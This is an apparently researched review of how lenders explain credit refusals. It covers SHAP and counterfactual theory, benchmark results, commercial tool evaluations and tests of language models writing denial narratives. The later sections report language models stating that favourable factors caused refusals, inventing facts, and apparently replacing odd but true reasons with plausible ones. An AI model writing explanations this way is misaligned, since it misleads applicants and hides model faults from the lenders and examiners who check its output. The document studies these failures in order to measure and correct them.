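Robust here means continuous, so a tiny change in the file can't make the attributions jump. The theorem applies to any measure of improvement that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, provided that improvement is neither impossible nor automatic and that applicants can change their files to some extent. For every such measure, some continuous model has no attribution method that is both recourse sensitive and robust.

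The model *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows why. Suppose people want to raise the output by 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. Anyone above 0.75 has to move up, anyone below −0.75 has to move down, and either direction works for anyone in between. A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in the middle, where it would give no direction to someone who could have improved. An attribution that gives a useful direction to everyone who can improve must therefore be discontinuous.

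Counterfactual explanations that find the nearest successful change always provide recourse, so they are not robust, except when the set of approved files is convex. In a convex set, every file on a straight line between two approved files is also approved. The nearest approved file is then unique, and it shifts smoothly as the applicant's file changes. A linear scorecard with a cutoff satisfies this condition, but few complex models do.

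Another solution is to offer several options at once, so that a person in the middle learns about both directions. If a lender must choose, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. That seems right, since two similar applicants can receive different advice that is correct for each of them. Even in a linear model, a printed list of two reasons changes abruptly whenever the second and third factors swap ranks, so an unstable list is not necessarily unfaithful.

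### When an explanation carries information

Even an accurate explanation may reveal nothing about how the model treats other files. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this with a framework they first circulated in 2025. They begin with what the recipient already knows, expressed as a class *F* of models the lender might be using. Her own score narrows the class, and the explanation may narrow it further:

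*F*-predict = models in *F* that give her the same score

*F*-explain = models in *F*-predict that also give her the same explanation

The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other people, the models in *F*-explain can produce fewer patterns of scores than those in *F*-predict. If a lender explains a score by repeating it, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but the two classes are identical and the applicant learns nothing from it.

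| Method | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope at the applicant's file) | Any differentiable function | Slopes are limited and can't change too fast |
| SHAP, interventional version | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Any file with the opposite decision | A continuous function or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
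| The nearest file with the opposite decision | – | Informative in all the classes above |

An applicant who knows that the lender's tree has a single split can infer from a nonzero SHAP value for her income that the split is on income, so nobody's account balance affects their score. If she knows only that the lender uses some tree, she can infer nothing from the same value about any finite sample of other people.

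This is because her SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for files that match hers exactly on at least one feature. If features vary continuously, other applicants almost never match her exactly on any of them. A deep enough tree can put each of those applicants in a separate, tiny region of the feature space and give them any score, while keeping her SHAP values the same. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

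If a file is the nearest one to a refused applicant's that the lender would approve, the lender would refuse every closer file. However, the search methods used in practice rarely guarantee finding the nearest one.

The theorem on SHAP assumes that every combination of feature values is possible. Correlation between features can make SHAP even less informative. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, two features always have the same value, and SHAP is uninformative even for simple step functions. The model's scores for combinations that no applicant has can then change the explanation without changing anyone's prediction.

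This definition of "informative" is also very easy to meet. A tree of depth 30 can have about a billion endpoints, yet telling the recipient that the depth is at most 30 is enough to make SHAP informative. Günther and colleagues call the condition necessary but far from sufficient, and leave open how much information an explanation provides. Their framework also counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone with good evidence that lenders' models are usually smooth might reasonably learn more from an explanation than the framework counts.

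### Stating what an explanation guarantees

If knowledge about the model is missing, the lender can supply it. In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards based on this idea.

For a counterfactual, the lender looks for lower and upper limits *l* and *u* on each feature such that

*f*(*x*′) ≥ *t* for every file *x*′ between *l* and *u*

where *t* is now the score needed for approval. If the advised file lies inside this box, the advice holds while the applicant's other details stay within it too. A box with no upper limit on savings is what justifies the sample card's statement that saving more would also work. The lender can also look for a box around her present file in which everyone is refused and the same change would get everyone approved. In the German credit example, this covers applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

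Such a box can make an explanation informative, because it fixes the decision for a whole region of files instead of a single point. It also gives the applicant the local information that Bilodeau and colleagues showed she can't get from attributions. Because the card states exactly what the lender claims, it also answers the question that Shanklin and colleagues say a faithfulness measure leaves open.

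SHAP is harder to repair this way. Günther and colleagues' card for a medical diagnosis shows several SHAP explanations, how stable they are, and whether the attributions have a clear connection to the prediction. If features interact strongly, there is no such connection, and the card can only include a warning for the doctor.

The sample loan card uses a single decision tree, where the boxes are easy to find because each endpoint of the tree covers a box. For a neural network, the lender would have to prove that no file inside the box leads to refusal, which is much harder than testing a few files. The box may also be too small for the advice to be useful, but the applicant would at least know that. No card can protect her if the lender changes its model or cutoff before she reapplies.

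### Applying the theorems to one lender

Most of these results show that attributions can mislead people about some model in a large class, or that no method is reliable for every model in the class. A lender uses one model, and the theorems can't establish whether it is one of the bad cases. They also don't imply that a notice is false. In the income example, −0.30 is the correct gap from the reference under both models, and only the conclusion about a raise is unsafe.

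These results do rule out defending a notice by pointing to the method's properties. SHAP is complete and linear, but a lender with a neural network can't use that to argue that its reasons must be good advice, because the impossibility theorem applies to methods with those properties. The lender needs evidence about its own model. If it has constrained the network so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk, as Nair and colleagues did for several features, the applicant can safely conclude that earning more won't count against her. That assurance comes from the constraint and would hold without any attribution.

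A lender with a linear scorecard is in a much better position, because a given change in a feature has the same effect on every applicant's score, and advice based on the nearest approved file changes smoothly as the applicant's file changes. The lender still has to choose a reference and decide what "principal" means, because the conflict between measures of faithfulness depends on what the notice means as well as on how complex the model is.

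An examiner can often check one applicant's notice without a theorem, by changing the named factors in her file and rerunning the lender's model. How often notices would fail this check is an empirical question.

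## Computational experiments on faithfulness and stability

Outsiders can rarely run a lender's model, so researchers have mostly tested explanations on models they trained themselves. They often use three public credit datasets: German Credit, with about 1,000 borrowers; HELOC, with about 10,000 holders of home equity credit lines; and Give Me Some Credit, with more than 100,000 borrowers. These datasets record who repaid, but not what lenders told the people they refused.

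### Models with a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model simple enough that they already know how it works. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) did this with logistic regression in *OpenXAI*. They treated the model's coefficients as the correct answer and measured how many of the features with the largest coefficients each method also ranked highest. The table gives averages for 1,000 HELOC cases. The last column shows how far the predicted probability moved when they altered a method's top features.

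| Method | Top features that match | Top features that match in the same position | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random list | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.039 |
| SHAP | 19.5% | 2.9% | 0.045 |
| Slope times feature value | 20.5% | 2.9% | 0.046 |
| LIME | 91.0% | 68.2% | 0.076 |
| Slope alone | 100% | 100% | 0.076 |

SHAP did barely better than a random list, but this doesn't mean that it explained the model badly. A coefficient is the same for every applicant, whereas a SHAP value also depends on how far the applicant is from the average. In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of feature *i* is

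*φᵢ* = *wᵢ* (*xᵢ* − average of *xᵢ*)

where *wᵢ* is the coefficient and *xᵢ* the applicant's value. Suppose the coefficient is 1.0 for late payments and 0.6 for card use, with both features on the same scale. A refused applicant has an average number of late payments, but her card use is 2 units above average. Her SHAP values are 0 for late payments and 1.2 for card use. The benchmark would mark SHAP down for ranking card use first, yet a notice that blamed her late payments would be wrong about her. A lender that went by the coefficients would give everyone it refused the same reasons.

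The other rows support this reading. The slope of a logistic regression is its coefficients multiplied by a single number, so "slope alone" was bound to get a perfect score. "Slope times feature value" also uses the applicant's own values, and scored about the same as SHAP. Methods that recover the coefficients do well on this test, which is useful to a developer but isn't what a denial notice needs.

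Researchers can also generate artificial data from a rule they chose, but a model trained on the data may learn a different rule. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the outcome depends only on features A and B, but these are correlated with C and D. A model could predict accurately from C and D alone, and an explanation that correctly named C and D would then count as an error. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making the features independent within each group of cases, and they prove that any accurate model must then follow the intended rule. Credit features are rarely independent, so such data leave out one of the main difficulties of explaining credit decisions.

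A newer benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), calculates the correct attributions for each artificial case separately. It includes linear data, nonlinear data with few relevant features, and data with interactions between features. The paper's own method gave the most accurate attributions for individual cases, but the same researchers designed the method and the test.

Any such benchmark must also define a correct answer before it can compute one. If a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 points of risk, someone must decide whether to assign 2 or 4 points to each. Sarpong and Commey state that, for models in general, there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against. Known-answer tests can expose a method that names features the model ignores, but they can't establish the right ranking of reasons for a lender's model.

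### Removing the named features

Removal tests, which don't require a known correct explanation, alter the features that an explanation names and measure how much the prediction changes. In the HELOC experiment, altering LIME's top features changed the predicted probability by 0.076, compared with 0.045 for SHAP's. But if every feature is altered by a similar amount, this test also favors features with large coefficients. A test for denial notices would instead replace the applicant's values for the named features with those of an approved applicant.

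Agarwal and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they altered the features that a method ranked as unimportant. They compared the results for men and women and found that several methods were more faithful for one sex than for the other. The gap was clearest for SHAP and for slope times feature value on an income dataset. A lender that checks only average faithfulness could therefore miss that its notices are less accurate for women.

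The usual objection to removal tests is that the altered file may describe someone who couldn't exist. This objection also applies to interventional Shapley values. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues list sensitivity to unrealistic inputs among SHAP's known weaknesses. A removal test may not detect this weakness, because it often relies on the same kind of unrealistic file.

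Sudjianto and Burakov measured a model's error on files that combined parts of a refused applicant's record with parts of a passing applicant's. They could do this because they knew the true default risk of every file in their simulation. The model's typical error, in log-odds, was 0.20 to 0.23 for ordinary applicants, 0.23 to 0.30 for refused applicants and 0.24 to 0.27 for the mixed files, so it was about as accurate on the mixed files as on refused applicants. However, the researchers always changed card balance, limit and use together. A method that changes one feature at a time would produce less realistic files, and the errors could be larger.

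Another response is to delete the top-ranked features for everyone, train a new model on the rest and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model is then never given an impossible file. When *AGOP-IxG* applied this test to real data, the retrained models' accuracy differed by only about 1.7 percent across explanation methods, so the test hardly distinguished between the methods.

Correlated features could explain such a result. If a tester deletes "late payments in the last six months" and retrains the model, the new model can use "late payments in the last year" instead. Retraining also measures how useful a feature is across the whole population to a model that the lender doesn't use, while a denial notice concerns one applicant and the model used to refuse her.

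The scores from removal tests are also imprecise. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, cite a finding that common faithfulness measures can be off by about 30 percent. They also cite a review in which more than 80 percent of studies on explaining fraud detection judged the explanations by the accuracy of the model's predictions, mistakenly assuming that a good model comes with good explanations.

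### Agreement between methods

Researchers can also run several methods on the same prediction and compare the lists. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues proposed six measures for this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The simplest, as defined in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

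Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. Sign agreement counts only shared features that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two measures compare the order of features across the full lists or a chosen set.

Suppose one method lists late payments, inquiries, income and card use, and another lists card use, late payments, file age and income. The lists share three of four features, so feature agreement is 0.75. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Feature agreement matters more for the reasons Regulation B requires, while rank agreement matters more for credit-score factors, which have to appear in order.

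High feature agreement can be due to chance when a dataset has few features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* applied the measures to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The version in OpenXAI has seven features. Two random lists of four would share 57 percent of their entries on average, and two lists of all seven would always contain the same features. With hundreds of features, random lists of four would share almost nothing on average.

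Later researchers cite this work as evidence that explanation methods often disagree substantially about the same prediction. The OpenXAI results show how large the disagreement can be on credit data, even for a logistic regression, one of the simplest models a lender could use. On HELOC, 91 percent of LIME's top features were among those with the largest coefficients, compared with 19.5 percent of SHAP's. The two methods can therefore have shared at most 28.5 percent of their top features on average (19.5 percent plus the remaining 9 percent of LIME's).

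Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so it doesn't prove that either was wrong. LIME's values were close to the coefficients, while SHAP measures the applicant's distance from a reference. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because two methods that share a questionable assumption can produce the same list.

Disagreement is harder to justify when both programs estimate Shapley values. Uddin and Aziz compared two SHAP programs on 200 transactions scored by a fraud-detection neural network and found a correlation of only 0.49 between the programs' feature rankings. A bank that switched from one program to the other could give different reasons for the same decisions while still reporting that it used SHAP.

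### Running SHAP twice

Even a single program can give different reasons for the same decision when someone runs it again. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant from the German Credit dataset whom a neural network confidently classed as a bad risk. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, with the same model, applicant and prediction, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

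To find out how common this is, the researchers explained each prediction five times, each time using a new random sample of 100 reference records, which SHAP software calls the background. They tested five types of model on four datasets and counted how often the top three features differed between pairs of runs by more than a threshold. They set the threshold using rankings they had shuffled by a controlled amount. The table gives the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

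| Dataset | Records | Comparisons in which the top three differed more than the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% |
| Income (Virginia) | 45,960 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% |

Unlike these percentages, how often the leading feature changed doesn't depend on how much shuffling the researchers chose as their threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons. More careful sampling of the background reduced this to 32 percent. On German Credit and Diabetes, the usual leading feature stayed first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs, so the extreme German Credit example isn't typical.

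The attributions themselves changed little, and almost no comparison exceeded the threshold on a standard measure of distance between two sets of attributions. The rankings could still change because many attributions were close together. If income has an attribution of 0.051 and card use 0.049, a very small error reverses their order. A lender that monitors only the size of the changes would conclude that its explanations are stable, even though applicants with identical files could receive different reasons.

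The results don't translate directly into a rate of unreliable denial notices. They cover all test cases, not just refusals, and they rank features by the size of their effect, whether they helped or hurt the person, while a notice lists only factors that hurt. A notice may also have room for four reasons, in which case swaps among the top four would change only their order. On the other hand, a model with hundreds of features has many more near-ties than one with ten.

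For Give Me Some Credit, the variation should come almost entirely from the choice of 100 background records. The dataset's ten features can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, and Hwang and colleagues allowed the program to try exactly that many, so the calculation could cover every combination. A lender can eliminate this variation by always using the same records.

However, repeatable explanations can differ from those based on the full training data. K-Means, a common shortcut that replaces the background with a small set of typical records, greatly reduced the variation between runs. But when Hwang and colleagues compared its results for a decision tree with those from the full training data, the top three features differed by more than the threshold in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for ordinary random samples. An auditor who checked only whether the lender could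 reproduce its reasons would still prefer K-Means to random sampling.

The full training data aren't necessarily the right reference, since a lender may want to compare refused applicants only with approved ones. The experiment measures a shortcut's error for a chosen reference.

A lender also can't limit its checks to borderline applicants. Explanations of confident predictions were generally more stable, but for several types of model on Give Me Some Credit, they were less stable than explanations of uncertain predictions. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the range of results. Most applicants would have little use for it. A lender could instead average the runs, choose the reasons from the average and keep the spread on file. Repeated runs can be slow, since 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor and five runs take five times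 as long. The fast methods for decision trees take much less time.

### Training the model again

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Hwang and colleagues retrained models with new random seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed. On the small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed them more. Small datasets leave more room for different models that fit about equally well.

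Uddin and Aziz found that SHAP explanations were much more stable for some types of model than others, using data on 590,540 online transactions, some of them fraudulent. They measured how well SHAP's feature rankings agreed across 30 random resamples of the data, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.99, and a neural network designed for sequences scored 0.50. Explanations of that network that named five features were also barely more faithful than random ones.

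A third model's ranking was stable, with a perfect score of 1.00, but SHAP explained only the last part of that network. The inputs to that part were numbers computed by earlier layers, so a customer couldn't have recognized anything in the ranking.

XGBoost and the sequence network were similarly accurate, but their overall feature rankings were not significantly correlated. Each ranking could still be faithful to its own model. If a lender switches from one model to the other, an applicant who reapplies may get entirely different reasons, and improving SHAP would not prevent this.

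In Sudjianto and Burakov's credit simulation, replacing XGBoost with either of two similar programs left the main reason unchanged for 94 to 97 percent of refused applicants. The models learned from 100,000 records, which would make them less likely to reach different solutions. Sudjianto and Burakov also combined the features into six groups, so a switch from one measure of late payment to another didn't count as a new reason.

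All these experiments assume that the lender wants accurate explanations. Günther and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can build a model for which these methods list only harmless features.

### Commercial tools on credit bureau data

The experiment closest to a lender's task comes from the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools from seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They also tested their own versions of LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Some companies opted out of parts of the evaluation.

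The data came from a major US credit bureau and covered a representative sample of consumers from 2009 to 2017, with 652 features. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with 44 features, and a larger neural network and an XGBoost model that could use all 652. Four of the companies contributed six more models.

They judged the tools on three criteria. Fidelity was whether a tool reliably found features related to the model's decisions, consistency was whether different tools found the same features, and usability was whether the results helped with a practical task, such as advising consumers how to improve their chances.

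For denial notices, the fidelity tests checked the features that a tool named for a refused applicant in two ways. The first test was whether the model usually refused other people with similar credit characteristics. The second was whether improving the named features lowered the predicted risk more than improving random features, or features closely correlated with the named ones. The comparison with correlated features is more demanding, because a tool that names 30-day late payments when the true cause is 60-day late payments will still easily beat a random choice.

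Some tools did well on both tests, while others did no better than correlated or even random features. The weaker tools did badly on simple models as well as complex ones, but the gap between the best and worst was larger for complex models. No tool was best at every task. A lender therefore can't assume that its reasons are accurate just because it bought a commercial product or uses a well-known method.

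Tools with high fidelity mostly agreed with each other, especially once the researchers took correlations into account. With complex models, one tool might name 60-day mortgage delinquencies and another 90-day ones, but most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers combined such features into a broader category, like "mortgage delinquency". Notices usually state reasons at about that level, so disagreement studies that compare individual features can exaggerate how much the notices would differ.

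Hwang and colleagues didn't group features this way, so it is unclear how many of the changes they found would remain after grouping. Grouping wouldn't have helped the German Credit applicant much, since savings and loan duration belong to different categories.

The evaluation didn't cover the notice itself. The credit bureau required the researchers to mask some feature names, so they couldn't test whether a lender would translate the results into the right reasons. They also had no known correct answers to compare the results with, so they could show that a tool beat random features, but not that it had found the most important ones. And their models hadn't gone through the repeated testing and revision that a lender's models would.

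Blattner and colleagues also kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender can't use the report to choose a product. Their tests are more useful than a ranking of products would be, because a lender can repeat them on its own model and refused applicants, and an examiner could ask to see the results. The tests don't require agreement on which attributions are correct. A lender whose tool does no better than randomly chosen features would have little basis for saying that its notices are accurate.

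### Choosing whom to compare with

In the SHAP experiments, the background records represent the people with whom an applicant is compared, so resampling them changes the comparison group. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, deliberately switching this group from random passing applicants to similar ones changed the main reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing XGBoost with a similar program changed it for only 3 to 6 percent.

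The most common change, from late payments to card debt, affected 11 percent of applicants. In these cases, the similar passing applicants had an average of 1.02 accounts at least 30 days late and used 38 percent of their card limits, while the random ones had an average of 0.61 and used 53 percent. Compared with the similar applicants, the applicant's late payments were less unusual and her card use stood out more. For another 5 percent of applicants, the change was from card debt to late payments.

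Even a faithful explanation can include an absurd reason. The applicant whose main reason switched from a seriously overdue account to card debt also had an account more than 24 years old. When she was compared with random passing applicants, the age of her credit file was the second-largest factor against her, at 0.40. A notice with two reasons would have told her that the length of her credit history counted against her. The model wasn't at fault, since the true formula gave 0.46. The researchers had built the simulation so that, at high levels of card use, a younger file meant lower risk. When she was compared with similar applicants, the age of her file contributed nothing.

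A lender couldn't use any faithfulness test to choose between these two notices, because each is correct for its own reference group. The official comments on Regulation B don't specify which of the applicants who narrowly qualified should make up that group.

A simulation can't establish how often real notices would change. The size of the effect depends on how varied the passing applicants are, and a small lender may have few to choose from. When Sudjianto and Burakov applied their method to the real HELOC data, using a cutoff they set themselves, only 45 to 76 people had narrowly passed. They compared each refused applicant with 30 of these, a large part of the group. Still, if the simulation is even roughly right, regulators could do more to make notices consistent by specifying the reference group than by requiring a better algorithm.

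### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Following Rudin's advice to avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions would remove most of these problems. Günther and colleagues quote her 2019 warning that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". With a scorecard, the lender can explain a decision using the same points that determined it. This doesn't require random sampling, and the same file always gets the same points.

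Günther and colleagues support part of this argument with a conjecture that a model can have useful post-hoc explanations for everyone only if it is already simple. They have proved one version of this. If they are right, post-hoc methods are least dependable for the models that most need them. But a model can be simple in the mathematical sense, for instance because its trees have limited depth, and still be far too large for a person to read. Post-hoc methods could be valuable for such models.

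The main argument against interpretable models is that they predict less accurately. Blattner and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
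| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Six models from the companies | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

Out of 100 pairs, each with one defaulter and one person who repaid, XGBoost would rank about 87 correctly and logistic regression about 82. This gap matters to applicants as well as lenders, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid or approves more who will default. But XGBoost also had many more features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a complex model. The small neural network, which had the same 44 features as the logistic regression, did worse.

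The companies' models suggest that interpretable models may lose less accuracy than the logistic regression did. One company used only 20 features and a proprietary method designed to be easier to interpret. The report doesn't match scores to models, but the lowest of the six scores was 0.844, so the 20-feature model scored at least 0.024 above the logistic regression and at most 0.027 below the best model. Another company constrained its XGBoost model so that, for most features, an increase could move the predicted risk in only one direction, and the same limits apply to its score. These results don't prove Rudin's claim that interpretable models often lose no accuracy, but the loss could be quite small. The evaluation didn't test whether people could understand the 20-feature model.

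Software vendors reply that lenders can keep complex models and still explain them accurately. Zest AI (2025), which sells lending models, responds to arguments for interpretable models that it attributes to "legacy industry participants" trying to sway the industry. It calls some post-hoc methods problematic and says that inferior ones can lead to inaccurate notices, but it reports an experiment that it says confirms the accuracy of its own technology. Zest AI has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It took part in the FinRegLab evaluation, but the results are anonymous, so they can't confirm its claim.

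The FinRegLab results support a more limited version of the reply, since some tools found relevant features even in complex models. A lender that uses such a tool and repeats the fidelity tests on its own model has a reasonable case for keeping that model. An interpretable model is the safer choice for a lender that can't or won't run the tests, particularly if its AUC is only two or three points lower.

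A lender that uses an interpretable model still has to choose a reference to compare applicants against. Even on a scorecard that only added up four numbers, the reasons given to the applicant with 130 points changed with the comparison group.

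## Tests of language models that write or give the reasons

SHAP and similar methods produce numerical attributions, which someone has to turn into sentences before an applicant can use them. Companies increasingly use language models for this. Some also let the model make the decision, for example on job applications, and then ask it for its reasons. A checker can compare a model's text with the attributions it was given to rewrite, but if the model made the decision itself, there are no such numbers and researchers have to test its reasons in other ways.

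### From a SHAP table to a letter

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately five language models write explanation narratives, which put attributions into ordinary sentences. They trained a scoring model on each of four public datasets, which covered German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with a bad result. For the loan applicants, this was a refused loan. The other results were hypothetical: a refused promotion for the employees, compulsory remedial classes for the school students and rejection from law school for the law students.

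For each person, the language model received the three features with the largest SHAP values, whether they helped or hurt. The prompt also explained SHAP values and gave the person's file, typical values for accepted people, the predicted probability and the threshold. A second language model then extracted the claims from each narrative, and the researchers compared them with the prompt. Value accuracy is the share of stated feature values that are correct. Sign accuracy is the share of top features that the narrative correctly presents as helping or hurting the person. Rank accuracy is the share of top features that the narrative puts in the right order of importance.

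| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Sign errors are probably the most harmful, because an applicant who reads that a strength counted against her may try to get rid of it. The percentages are also per feature, so they overstate how often a whole narrative is right. If errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get all three directions right in about 96 percent of narratives, and GPT-4o mini in 36 percent. Errors probably cluster in the same narratives, which would raise both figures. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, so a lender using newer ones might do better.

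### Plausible falsehoods

In 86 percent of the sign errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. The two smallest models described more than half of all favorable features this way, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 3 percent.

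The clearest case is work experience in the Saudi data. One to five years of experience always lowered an employee's predicted risk of quitting, so it counted in favor of promotion. GPT-4o mini reversed the direction of this effect in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Many managers might agree with that reasoning, but it contradicts the pattern the scoring model had learned.

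Language models also made up reasons when there were none to give. In a third of the student cases, all three top features had lowered the predicted risk of failing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented some of these strengths as risks, for example by writing to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It wrote to employees with outside job offers that they had few, and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

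The input to the language models was partly to blame. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes at a predicted risk of only 10 percent, so a student could do well compared with the SHAP reference and still be over the threshold. Comparing her with students just under the threshold would have avoided this, because attributions add up to the score gap and at least one feature would therefore have counted against her. A US lender can also give the language model only the factors that hurt the applicant, which should prevent most plausible falsehoods of this kind.

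In an earlier experiment from the same research group, language models apparently corrected explanations that seemed wrong. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, secretly reversed the signs and order of the top four features before giving them to four language models. If the models had copied the table, about 4 percent of the signs in their narratives should have matched the original ones, but 15 to 31 percent did.

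This is a serious problem for denial notices. If a fault makes a lender's model penalize applicants for a good payment record, an accurate notice would reveal the fault. A language model writing the notice might replace that odd reason with a sensible one, which Regulation B forbids.

### Errors that fall unequally

A language model can mislead some groups more often than others even when it treats everyone alike. In the Saudi data, 53 percent of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 percent of men. GPT-4o mini therefore got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37 percent of women, but for 70 percent of men. It got the direction right for 34 percent of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 percent of older ones. When the researchers relabeled the young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy changed only from 34 to 32 percent, which shows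 that the error came from the experience figure rather than the stated age.

Other differences did come from the stated characteristic. For 38 percent of non-white law school applicants and 12 percent of white ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that race and gender had played no role. This disclaimer was true, but it took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives with the disclaimer mentioned 11 percent of the features outside the top three, compared with 24 percent in those without it. GPT-4o mini mentioned health for 28 percent of students in poor health and 2 percent of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the scoring model had not used health. GPT-4.1's narratives were slightly less positive for boys than for girls, based on counts of positive and negative words.

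Leaving protected characteristics out of the prompt mostly removed the differences in tone and in what the narratives covered. It couldn't fix the errors about work experience, because the prompt still included the experience figure. It also made GPT-4o mini misstate more facts, and the share of values it reported correctly for women fell from 96 to 84 percent. Van den Bulck and colleagues still found significant group differences unless they both withheld these characteristics and used one of the two most accurate models. With 100 people per dataset, they could have missed smaller differences.

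They worry that poorer institutions will send less accurate explanations, because accuracy rose with the price of the model. At the prices they list, though, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably write a narrative for less than a cent. Privacy is a better reason to choose a small model, since a lender can run it on its own computers without sending applicants' files to another company.

### Checking and correcting narratives

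The earlier experiment had better results for unmanipulated explanations. Sign accuracy was 96 percent or higher for all four models, about the same as the 97 percent for narratives the researchers wrote themselves. With a shorter prompt that had fewer instructions, it fell to between 77 and 92 percent. These tests weren't limited to adverse decisions, so the language models less often had to justify a refusal with a favorable feature. They also didn't include models as small as GPT-4o mini.

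*NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical narratives covered features making up 94 percent of total SHAP weight. This measures whether a narrative mentions the important features, but not whether it correctly states if each one raised or lowered the prediction.

Since the correct numbers are on file, a program can find many errors before a letter goes out. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) began with 100 narratives about the top four features, chosen as the worst of four batches. Average sign accuracy was 96 percent, yet 30 narratives contained at least one error in value, sign or rank. When a checker told Claude Sonnet 4.5 which features were wrong and in what respect, the number of narratives with errors fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. More detailed instructions on how to fix the errors left 8 or 9 narratives with errors. Also asking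 for smoother prose lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets.

The checker can also be wrong, because it relies on a language model to extract the claims. He and Martens found that it sometimes flagged accurate narratives. A majority vote among five language models improved the results for four of the five models that wrote the narratives. A lender could avoid most of this work by writing one fixed sentence for each factor and direction. The letters would be less fluent, but no language model could reverse the direction of a factor's effect.

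### A true reason that doesn't help

Even an accurate letter can leave out something the person needs to fix. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whose application for US public housing failed because its assets were above the limit. The family also owned a suitable home, which alone was enough to disqualify it. A language model with access to the rules and the file mentioned only the assets, so if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

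The decision in this case followed fixed rules, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly what would change it. He counts an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval. When several sets of facts each justify a refusal, an explanation that cites only one set passes this test only if that set shares a fact with each of the others. Assets and home ownership are separate facts, so an explanation that cites only one of them fails.

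He tested 20 language models on seven rule systems, including food assistance, public housing and student aid. For refusals with several possible reasons, the strongest commercial models gave useful explanations 92 to 99 percent of the time, and the weakest open model did so 23 percent of the time. Among explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37 percent would still have left the person refused after fixing everything the explanation mentioned. The default prompt asked for only two to four sentences for an audit log, which encourages omissions. Asking for every applicable rule helped every open model that had room to improve.

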